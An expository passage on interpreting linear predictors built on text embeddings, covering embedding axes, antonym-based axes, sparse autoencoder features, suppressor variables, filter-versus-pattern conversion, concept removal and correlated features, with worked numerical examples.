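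A single dimension may have no fixed meaning. The best single dimension for a category had an average AUC of about 0.80 on Qwen 3.5-4B. A dimension would have that AUC if, for example, it were positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other words. If one word in a hundred names an animal, only about 4% of the words with a positive value would be animals. Reversing one dimension or a small group had no effect on the output, which began to change only after about 200 to 500 dimensions were reversed. The dimensions that encoded a category in one layer overlapped with those in another layer no more than expected by chance.

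The results may also not depend on the original axes. A pattern over hundreds of dimensions is close to a direction, and signs can be used to estimate directions in any basis. Two vectors separated by an angle θ have opposite signs on a randomly chosen axis with probability θ/180°, so counting how often their signs agree over many random axes gives an estimate of the angle. Kisako and colleagues describe a long-established compression method based on this fact. If a category's tokens point in roughly similar directions, their signs should still agree on many axes after a random rotation, and reversing those signs would probably still suppress the category.

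Nalagatla's main comparisons use untrained networks, random sets of example tokens and random dimensions. They show that training creates the categories and that the sign patterns are specific to them. But they don't include randomly rotated axes, so they don't show that the original axes work better than others. Nalagatla claims only that the original axes are good enough for reading categories without training a probe, not that they are unique or optimal, and the evidence supports that claim.

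### Which embeddings the evidence covers

The evidence for and against favoured axes comes mostly from different kinds of vectors. The proofs that training does not determine the axes apply to static word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. The dropping experiments used finished text embeddings and a fine-tuned BERT. Most of the evidence for favoured axes comes from inside language models, where Adam and other per-coordinate steps act directly. Nalagatla's language experiments also used internal vectors, mostly from tokens processed alone, and the sign patterns may not survive averaging over a whole review.

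Less is known about the final text embeddings that linear predictors often use. Encoders are commonly trained to compare texts by the angles between their vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves those angles unchanged, so this training objective does not favour the original axes over any others, although the optimiser may.

Anyone interpreting a particular encoder's dimensions can use de Varda and colleagues' control, which involves labeling the dimensions using one set of texts, checking how well the labels hold on another, then applying one random rotation to all the vectors and repeating both steps. If the labels for the rotated dimensions are equally convincing, the original dimensions are no more interpretable than the rotated ones.

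## Replacing raw dimensions with features that can be named

Since the score doesn't depend on which axes we use, we can look for axes that people can name. We can either choose the names first and build the axes from them, or let a network learn the axes and then try to name them.

### Axes between opposite words

In *The POLAR Framework*, Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) build axes from pairs of antonyms. The idea comes from the semantic differential, a psychological questionnaire in which people place a concept on scales such as "hard" to "soft". For each pair, they subtract one word's static vector from the other's:

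p₁ = v(hot) − v(cold)

They then write each word's vector as a weighted sum of these differences, u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …, and the numbers u₁, u₂ and so on become the word's new coordinates. The conversion is linear, so it works equally well on the average vector of a text. If the pairs can reproduce that vector exactly, the score is

z = b + u₁(w·p₁) + u₂(w·p₂) + …

The weight on the hot–cold axis, w·p₁, is simply the linear predictor's score for "hot" minus its score for "cold".

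The names are clear, but each pair's contribution depends on which other pairs are in the list. Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs for vectors with 300 dimensions, so each vector can be written as a combination of the pairs in infinitely many ways. Their method picks the coordinates with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose two pairs, good–bad and fast–slow, are enough to describe some vectors, and good–bad adds 2 points to a review's score. If we also include nice–nasty and it has the same direction as good–bad, each of those two pairs will add 1 point. The method also becomes unstable when the number of pairs is close to the number of dimensions, and Mathew and colleagues left results near 300 pairs out of their graphs.

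With all the pairs, accuracy changed little. It rose from 81.6% to 82.1% on film reviews for averaged word2vec vectors, and fell from 94.7% to 92.2% on telling baseball posts from hockey posts. We expect small changes because so many pairs should preserve all the information in the original vectors.

To see whether the axes made sense to people, Mathew and colleagues showed three annotators ten axes for each of 100 words, with five being those with the largest coordinates and five coming from the bottom half. The axis that annotators chose most often was among the method's top five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. The annotators' full set of five matched the method's for only 9% of the words, but the annotators also disagreed with one another after the first two or three axes.

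Readers can still mistake the direction of a named axis. In an example about religious news, the paper's text lists −0.15 on the criminal–pastor axis for the article classified as Christian, but its table lists that value for the article classified as atheist.

### Learned sparse features

Antonym pairs can only capture distinctions that someone thought to list. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) instead trained a small network to rewrite each 300-dimensional word vector as 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them 0, and to rebuild the original vector from those numbers. They reasoned that people describe things by a few characteristic properties. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but wouldn't list the landmarks it lacks.

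The training penalised errors in the rebuilt vector, features that were active too often, and feature values that fell between 0 and 1 rather than at either end. Subramanian and colleagues then ran a word intrusion test, in which people tried to spot one intruder among four of a dimension's top words. They found the intruder for 68% of the new dimensions built from GloVe, compared with 23% of GloVe's own, which is barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

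Using 2,000 or more dimensions made them easier to interpret but much less useful for classification, while using 500 made them harder to interpret. At the extreme, giving every word its own dimension would make the dimensions perfectly clear but lose what makes embeddings useful.

SPINE is an early example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of a large learned set. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply SAEs to embeddings of whole texts, using over 420,000 abstracts of scientific papers. A common version has two steps:

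a = ReLU(TopK(W(x − c) + h))

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The encoder first subtracts a constant vector c from the text vector x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix W and adds a learned vector h. This gives one number per feature. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU also sets any negative numbers to zero. The resulting numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, are the features' activations. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds everything up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W, h, c and the directions to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small.

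This training does not take meaning into account. Researchers usually name a feature by giving a language model some texts where the feature is strongly active and others where it is weak or inactive, then asking what distinguishes the two groups.

### Splitting an existing score over the features

An SAE can explain a linear predictor that somebody has already fitted to the dense vectors. Write r for the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that x = x̂ + r. Substituting this into the score gives

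z = b + w·x = (b + w·c) + a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r

Each active feature contributes its activation times w·dᵢ, the fixed amount by which one unit of activation raises or lowers the score. The rest of the score is a constant plus the contribution from r.

In the earlier example, "slow but charming" has the vector (1, 1), and the linear model has weights (2, −1) and no intercept. An invented SAE has c = (0.7, 0.8) and two active features for this text. The first, which we might name "praises charm", has direction (0.8, −0.6) and activation 0.5. The second, "complains about pace", has direction (0, 1) and activation 0.3.

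| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 + w·(0.7, 0.8) | +0.6 |
| Praises charm | 0.5 × 2.2 | +1.1 |
| Complains about pace | 0.3 × (−1) | −0.3 |
| Not reconstructed | w·(−0.1, 0.2) | −0.4 |
| Score | | 1.0 |

The reconstruction, (1.1, 0.8), is fairly close to the real vector, yet the missing part, r, affects the score more than the complaint does. This can happen because the SAE is trained to minimise the length of r, not its effect on a particular predictor. A report of feature contributions for a dense predictor should therefore include w·r.

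This split has two advantages over raw dimensions. Each feature's contribution stays the same if we rotate the text vectors, the weights and the SAE together. Zero also has a natural meaning, as it does for word counts, because an activation of 0 should mean that the feature is absent from the text.

### Fitting new weights on the features

Most applications do something different, which is to discard the dense predictor and fit a new one directly to the activations:

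z′ = b′ + v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

This score has no unreconstructed part, so the features explain all of it. But it belongs to a different predictor, which can't use information the SAE left in r and may make different predictions. Its weights may also differ from the old values of w·dᵢ, so an explanation of z′ doesn't explain z.

We can split z′ exactly over tokens if the SAE processes each token's vector separately and we average the activations. The score is then again a sum over every combination of token and feature, which we can total by token or by feature. If the SAE instead takes the whole text's vector, there is generally no exact split, because one token can change which features are in the top K.

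In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) process tokens separately but keep each feature's maximum activation over the text. Suppose a feature for praise has a weight of 2, and in a ten-token review it has an activation of 3 at "charming", 2.9 at "delightful" and 0 elsewhere. With averaging, the feature contributes 1.18 points, 0.60 from "charming" and 0.58 from "delightful". With the maximum, it contributes 6 points. We could attribute all 6 to "charming", but if its activation fell to 0 and nothing else changed, the score would drop by only 0.2, because the maximum would then be the 2.9 at "delightful". Since a maximum is not a sum of per-token terms, any division of the 6 points among tokens is a convention. However, the maximum avoids the dilution that averaging causes in long texts.

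### From features to hypotheses

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, uses new weights to find out what kinds of text go with an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder with 1,536 dimensions and SAEs with between 32 and 4,096 features.
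2. Fit a lasso model that predicts the outcome from the activations, and adjust the penalty until exactly the desired number of features, such as 20, have non-zero weights.
3. Show a language model ten texts in which a chosen feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and ask for a description of the difference. Do this three times and keep the description that best separates 200 further texts.

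Each description is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks. A language model marks which held-out texts fit the description, and a regression that includes all the other hypotheses tests whether those marks predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic tasks with known answers. They labelled Wikipedia articles or US bills as positive if they belonged to any of a few topics, then checked whether the method could recover those topics. They scored recovery with F1, which combines the share of texts marked as on a topic that really are with the share of texts on the topic that were marked, and equals 1 for a perfect match. They then tested the method on real data about headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of speakers in Congress.

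The table compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics, NLParam names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly.

| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five Wikipedia topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1, 15 Wikipedia topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
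| F1, five topics of bills | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant out of 20, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant out of 20, restaurants | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Significant out of 20, Congress | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses on real data, and 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. Its Congress analysis cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost about $70 and took 15 hours on a smaller sample. The synthetic results were more mixed, since HypotheSAEs led BERTopic by only 0.02 on bills, and BERTopic's descriptions there were closer to the true topics.

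The count of significant hypotheses is meant to reward distinct findings, but six of the 15 for restaurants are about staff or poor service. HypoGeniC also predicted the ratings slightly better, though it did so partly with hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which nearly restates the rating.

Comparisons with earlier research give more convincing evidence that the method finds something new. A list of 300 phrases that economists had identified as typical of one party predicted speakers' parties with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the hypotheses remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

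A clear name doesn't explain why a feature predicts the outcome. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in Congress. Republicans held the majority in the years the data covers, so the feature probably reflects who was running the proceedings rather than what the speakers believed.

### Applications to language models

Jiang and colleagues use SAE features to analyse the large volumes of text that language models produce and are trained on. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, whichever model wrote it. They then compare how often features occur in different datasets, look for features that occur together, group texts by chosen features, and search for texts with a given property.

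For instance, a comparison of answers to the same 1,000 prompts showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models. Finding differences this way cost between an eighth and half as much as having a language model read and compare the answers.

Another search used the features to find an odd link in the training data for a model called Tulu 3, between mathematical prompts and answers that expressed hope with the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then tested with new prompts whether the model had learned to say this. They confirmed that it had, particularly in response to problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even when the question was about programming.

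In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the features into a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The new model, SARM, takes the vector of the answer's last token from a middle layer of a language model and passes it through an SAE encoder. It then multiplies each activation by a newly fitted weight and adds up the results. The reward therefore splits exactly over features, but not over tokens.

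SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while the best conventional model in the comparison scored 72.5. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder replaced the trained one, so training the SAE helped. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose and other rewards hardly changed.

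Whether people can read the rewards is less certain. In the version built on Llama 3 8B, up to 192 features can be active for one answer, which is a long list even if every name is right. Some of the names also look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues name one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of their three examples of text that activates it is a chatbot's routine offer to answer further questions.

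### How readable are the scores?

In an older experiment, people predicted an image classifier's output better when it used fewer features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the classifier's final linear layer, which used 2,048 features for every class, with one that used only 20 to 30 per class. They showed people pictures illustrating five of the features used for an undisclosed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would match most strongly to that class. People guessed correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where chance was 33%.

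Both layers used the same underlying features, so the improvement came from having fewer non-zero weights. The dense layer's poor result is unsurprising, because five features are a tiny share of its 2,048 but a large share of the sparse layer's 20 or 30. The study used images, but Wong and colleagues found a similar problem in a BERT classifier of film reviews. When each layer was limited to its five highest-weighted features, the dense layer's accuracy fell from 92% to 53%, while the sparse layer's stayed at 90%. A short list of the largest weights can therefore badly misrepresent a dense model.

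The names given to SAE features can be wrong. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features in restaurant reviews and tested how well each description separated 100 texts with strong activations from 100 with weak ones. Across features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best description and 0.53 for the worst. Marking all 200 texts as positive, which requires no description, would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than the median for the worst descriptions.

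The choice of description also changes what a reader concludes. For one feature, the best description was about disputes over bills and refunds, which predicted lower ratings. The worst description of the same feature was about the restaurant's attempts to deal with a complaint, which had almost no relation to the rating.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far an inaccurate description can misstate a feature's relationship with the outcome. They compare two differences in average outcome, one between texts with and without the feature, and the other between texts that do and don't fit the description. The description's precision is the share of texts fitting it in which the feature is active, and its recall is the share of texts with the feature active that fit it. For an outcome between 0 and 1 and a rare feature, the gap between the two differences is at most about 1 minus the precision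 or recall, whichever is lower. If both were 0.79, the gap could be as large as 0.21. All but one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses involve differences smaller than that, so at this level of accuracy the proof gives little support for them, and the evidence has to come from the held-out test.

Better language models will probably write better descriptions, but a better description can't fix a feature that is inactive when it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 were active for at most half of the new texts, and 23 for at most a fifth.

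The new texts don't seem to be the cause. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of real examples. About 6% of well-described features is not a large share, although Tian and colleagues had excluded most of the features they sampled, many because they were too rare to test. These failures make a contribution score of zero ambiguous. If "complains about pace" adds nothing to a review's score, the review may still contain such a complaint.

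One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on texts about algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature, and using one feature instead of two makes the code sparser. Tian and colleagues found that, on average, features missed more cases in SAEs with more features.

The size of the feature set also affects how specific the features are. In an example from Movva and colleagues, an SAE with 16 features has one for any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 has separate features for high and low prices. If diners dislike high prices and like low ones, the single price feature might get a weight near zero, while the two separate features would get large weights with opposite signs. Movva and colleagues choose the size that predicts best on validation data, though neither set is the correct one. O'Neill and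 colleagues found that with larger sets, a language model was worse at predicting from a feature's description whether the feature would be active.

### Accuracy and discovery

Named features don't usually make a classifier more accurate. Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise two large evaluations from 2025 in *Position* (2026). Kantamneni and colleagues fitted classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that SAE features did no better than the language model's original vectors, even with little data or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that the SAE did worse than both logistic regression on the original vectors and asking a language model. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

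Peng and colleagues find the results unsurprising, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the vector it approximates. But they argue that accuracy is the wrong test, because the researchers in both evaluations already knew which concept they were looking for, and SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts. There are better tools for detecting surprise in headlines, but a list of predictive features can show that surprise matters to someone who didn't know it.

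This argument is sound for discovery, though two of the lead researchers behind it also developed HypotheSAEs. A hypothesis from a mediocre predictor can still hold up on new texts. The argument is much less helpful to someone who needs to explain the scores of a dense predictor already in use. Movva and colleagues found that replacing the embeddings with all the SAE features lowered the AUC on the headline data by 0.08, and larger SAEs didn't recover the loss. The features therefore lack some of the information a dense predictor uses to rank headlines, and a list of named contributions would not show what is missing.

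## Large weights on features that carry no signal

A feature can have a clear name and a large weight and still tell us nothing about the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with brain recordings. Suppose one electrode picks up the signal s that researchers want, plus a disturbance d such as the heartbeat, while another electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

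x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The heartbeat electrode gets a weight as large in magnitude as the other electrode's, although its readings are unrelated to s. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

### A suppressor in film reviews

In an invented text example, we predict whether a critic recommends a film (s = +1) or not (s = −1) from two named features of the review. The sentiment feature measures how positive the wording is. Critics use words like "gruesome" even about horror films they enjoy, which lowers this feature by 1, and the cheerful vocabulary of comedy reviews raises it by 1. The genre feature is +1 for comedies and −1 for horror films. Critics recommend half the films in each genre, so genre alone does not help predict the recommendation.

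Linear regression finds the weights (1, −1) and predicts every review perfectly.

| Review | Sentiment | Genre | Sentiment contribution | Genre contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, recommended | 2 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Horror, recommended | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Comedy, not recommended | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Horror, not recommended | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The recommended horror film gets its entire score from the genre feature. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that critics prefer horror films. Centring the features doesn't change this, because both already average zero.

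The genre feature does improve the predictions. A recommended horror film and a rejected comedy both have a sentiment of 0, so a predictor using only sentiment could get at most 75% of the reviews right.

A suppressor's weight can also be larger than the informative input's, and it can have either sign. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the input with the same average in both classes has twice the weight of the other input in the best solution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure depends on age, a good predictor will give age a weight to correct for this.

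### From filter to pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish the filter, meaning the weights that read a signal out of the data, from the pattern, which is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. They prove that one can convert a filter w into a pattern a by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

a = Sw / Var(z)

The matrix S contains each input's variance and its covariance with every other input, and Var(z) is the variance of the score. In the review example, the sentiment feature has a variance of 2 (1 from s and 1 from d), the genre feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives

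- sentiment: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- genre: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The score's variance is 1, so the filter (1, −1) becomes the pattern (1, 0). Each entry in Sw is the covariance between one input and the score. Reviews with higher scores therefore have more positive wording on average, but are no more likely to be about comedies.

Unlike contributions, the pattern's entries don't add up to a prediction. They are also the same for every text, so they give no separate explanation of why one particular horror film scored 1.

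Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal affected two corners of the square, and a stronger disturbance affected one of those corners and one other. The weights of a logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this correlation to 0.65 and a ridge penalty raised it to 0.76, while the converted patterns scored 0.96 to 0.99.

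The corner with only the disturbance got large weights in every version, and these were stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test. In methods such as HypotheSAEs, a suppressor could pass both the lasso step and the final regression test because it improves the combined prediction. Comparing the average outcome for texts with and without the suppressor would show that it has no relation to the outcome by itself.

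The conversion works for any linear predictor, but interpreting the result as the signal's own pattern requires some assumptions:

- **The predictor has isolated the signal.** If we fit the review example with a ridge penalty that adds the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, the weights shrink to (0.4, −0.2). The score is then 0.4s + 0.2d, so some of the genre effect remains, and the pattern's entries are in the proportion 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 0.
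- **The covariances come from representative texts.** The pattern would change if critics in another collection recommended more comedies than horror films.
- **Covariance captures the relationship.** It misses a feature that is high for both very good and very bad reviews and low for the rest.

A pattern also doesn't separate causes from things that accompany them. If favourable reviews tend to be longer, length will appear in the pattern even if its weight is zero. For raw embedding dimensions, the pattern's entries depend on the choice of axes, as the weights do, so the pattern is better read as a direction than entry by entry.

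### Tests with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested a range of explanation methods with a similar simulation. They generated 64-pixel images, trained linear classifiers to tell two classes apart, and used the AUC (0.5 is chance) to check whether each method gave more importance to pixels related to the class than to the others.

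Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The pattern came close to 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern to neural networks. But for single images, the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps looked almost the same as their averages over all images and barely resembled the image being explained. A method can therefore do well on this test while revealing little about an individual prediction.

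To find out why the methods differ, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a problem with one informative input and one suppressor. SHAP (including a version that allows for correlated inputs), LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor credit. The printed formula for integrated gradients squares the inputs, which can't be right for a linear model, but the correct result, the centred contribution, also credits the suppressor. The pattern gives the suppressor no credit, and neither does a method that measures how the average prediction varies with one input while the others vary naturally along with it.

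They also show that a common test of explanations favors explanations that credit suppressors. The test removes an input and measures how much worse the predictions get. In the review example, removing the genre feature raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, so the test would count genre as important.

For models that aren't linear, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal. It has two steps:

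1. Approximate the model around one input with a linear model, as LIME does.
2. Convert that linear model's weights into a pattern, using the covariances among training examples, with examples close to the input counting most.

In a small demonstration, the correct class depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign. The model received each signal mixed with a disturbance, plus a third input that contained only the disturbance. LIME, SHAP and the model's slopes all gave the third input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

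Gjølbye and colleagues then tested the method on images of simple shapes against noisy backgrounds. It clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But in the version with moving shapes and correlated noise, two ordinary edge detectors did as well or better. An edge detector uses no information about the classifier, so a method can do well on this benchmark without explaining the classifier well. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear.

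Gjølbye and colleagues also used the known answers to tune each method's settings, which nobody can do with real data. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the one being explained, and each feature must mean roughly the same thing in every example. Embedding dimensions and named features meet the second requirement better than word positions, since the tenth words of two reviews are usually unrelated.

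### Does a suppressor deserve credit?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an explanation method should credit an input only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They think most uses of explanations depend on this. A doctor who sees that age raised a patient's predicted risk may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age, or may distrust a good model because they know the disease is unrelated to age. An auditor who sees a large contribution from gender may suspect discrimination when the model is only using gender to remove gender-related variation from another input. And a suppressor is no use as a treatment target, since changing it can't affect the disease.

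The opposing view is that contributions describe the predictor, which does use the suppressor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that this kind of information may be useful for debugging. If the genre detector in the review example broke and labeled every film a comedy, the recommended horror film would wrongly score 0 − 1 = −1. The genre contributions would have shown that the predictor relied on the detector, but the pattern's zero would have suggested that the detector didn't matter.

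Critics reply that suppressors don't usually change by themselves. If the reviewer had liked a comedy as much as that horror film, the genre feature would have been 1 instead of −1, but the sentiment feature would have been 2 instead of 0, so the score would still have been 1. Across all the reviews, the score is unrelated to genre. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

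Both descriptions of the review predictor are correct. The contribution shows how the score would change if the genre feature changed and the sentiment feature stayed the same, while the pattern shows which features vary with the score in real reviews. The simulations can't show which is the better explanation, because they define an important input as one that is associated with the target. A method that exactly reports how a linear model combines its inputs will therefore score lower on such a test whenever there is a suppressor.

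We also have good reason not to treat the pattern as an explanation of the predictor. For ordinary linear regression, Sw equals the covariance between each input and the target, so we could calculate it without fitting a predictor. The critics' warning still applies to anyone who treats contributions as evidence about the target, as people often do when they try to explain why some headlines get more clicks. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of information by keeping only inputs that are both influential in the model and associated with the target. For an audit, it would be more useful to report the two facts separately, because the combined rule would discard inputs that are influential but not associated with the target, and the broken genre detector would affect an input of that kind.

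Wilming, Budding and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how often this problem arises in practice, and that the frequency may differ between fields. Their tests used simulated images rather than text embeddings.

### Removing a concept from internal vectors

The difference between filter and pattern matters when researchers remove a concept from a model's internal vectors, which they often do by subtracting each vector's component along a chosen direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the concept remains readable after they remove the filter direction but not after they remove the pattern direction.

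We can see this with the reviews by treating the two features as a vector and the critic's recommendation as the concept to remove. The filter is (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces both features with their average, s/2 + d. The original predictor now gives every review a score of 0, but the new values still depend on the recommendation. They are 1.5 for recommended comedies, 0.5 for rejected comedies, −0.5 for recommended horror films and −1.5 for rejected ones. A new linear predictor that counts only values above 1 as recommendations gets 75% of the reviews right.

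The pattern is (1, 0), so removing it sets the sentiment feature to 0 and leaves only genre, which carries no information about the recommendation.

Fel and colleagues prove the general result using the covariance between the vectors and the concept. This covariance always points along the pattern, so removing the pattern direction reduces it to zero. Removing any other single direction leaves part of it, which a new linear probe can use. For a concept that is either present or absent, a simple estimate of the pattern is the difference between the average vector with the concept and the average vector without it. The examples for this estimate must be balanced so that the concept varies independently of everything else.

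Fel and colleagues also compared the filter and pattern directions in an image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier could learn the background instead of the bird. To discourage this, they penalised it for relying on the background along a chosen direction. With the filter direction, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as they moved the direction towards the pattern, then levelled off.

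The proof covers only linear probes. In one experiment, a removal method based on the pattern lowered a refitted linear probe's AUC for the background to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe on the same vectors stayed above 0.98, so the vectors still contained information about the background.

Fel and colleagues point out that in a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights for a feature act as a filter, since they detect the feature, while the direction the decoder adds back acts as a pattern. They recommend using the encoder's weights to detect a concept and the decoder's direction to specify which concept a model shouldn't rely on.

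### When two features nearly coincide

When two features are so correlated that they are nearly identical, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. This problem differs from suppression, where the large weight is the best one for the task and would stay large with more data.

Suppose one feature detects praise and another detects enthusiasm. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The true weight of each is 0.5, and we fit a linear regression to 100 texts, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in the outcome. Across samples of 100 texts, each estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with 0.10 if the features were uncorrelated. In nearly half of the samples, one of the two estimated weights is negative.

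The sum of the weights is much more stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Because the features nearly always rise and fall together, the predictions depend mostly on this sum. Here are three sets of weights that we could easily get, applied to a text with values of 2.0 for praise and 2.1 for enthusiasm:

| Weights | Praise contribution | Enthusiasm contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
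| (0.5, 0.5) | +1.00 | +1.05 | 2.05 |
| (1.3, −0.3) | +2.60 | −0.63 | 1.97 |
| (−0.2, 1.2) | −0.40 | +2.52 | 2.12 |

The scores differ by at most 0.15, but enthusiasm counts strongly for the text in one case and against it in another. All three splits are exact. Someone who saw only the middle row might try to explain why enthusiasm makes the outcome worse, even though the minus sign is an accident of the sample.

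A ridge penalty stabilises the weights by favouring an equal split between the two features, but an equal split isn't evidence that both matter equally. Lasso may keep only one of them, and small chance variations in the data can determine which.

Converting the weights to a pattern gives nearly the same result for all three rows, with every entry between 0.98 and 1.01 before dividing by the score's variance. However, the pattern would look almost the same if only praise affected the outcome, because enthusiasm would still be correlated with praise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues acknowledge that patterns, like most other methods they discuss, can't separate strongly correlated signals.

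When the two features differ in too few texts, it is safer to report their combined contribution, which is about 2 points in every row. With 10,000 texts instead of 100, the standard deviation of each weight would fall to about 0.07, and it would make sense to interpret the two weights separately. In raw embeddings, hundreds of dimensions may overlap. Refitting the predictor on several random samples of the training texts is a simple way to see which contributions keep their size and sign.

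## Do the scores predict what happens when the text is changed?

Contribution scores give an exact forecast of how the prediction changes when one coordinate of the text vector changes. People often use them to forecast the effect of editing the text too, but those forecasts can be wrong in size and even in sign. For example, if "slow" counts against a review, cutting the word may still lower the review's predicted score.

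### Changing one coordinate

In the running example, where the weights are (2, −1), setting dimension 1 of "slow but charming" to its average lowers the score from 1 to 0. This 1-point drop is dimension 1's centred contribution, and it is the same whatever the other coordinates are. Contributions are therefore causal in the sense that they give the result of an intervention on the predictor's input.

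Janzing and colleagues argue that Shapley values should always use interventions of this kind. To compute a Shapley value, we need the expected output when we know only some of the inputs. For conditional Shapley values, we average the output over real cases that share the known values. For marginal Shapley values, we intervene by setting the known inputs by hand and drawing the others from all cases, ignoring any correlation with the known ones.

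Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both inputs are 0 or 1, each value occurs half the time, and the two inputs are always equal. For a case where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| What we know | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, learning first that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output by 1/2, because x₁ must then also be 1. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. Averaging the two cases gives x₂ a share of 1/4, the same as x₁, even though the model uses only x₁. With intervening, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

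Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers someone enters into an algorithm. The numbers cause the output no matter how the features affect one another, so we can work out the effect of changing a number without knowing anything about causes in the world.

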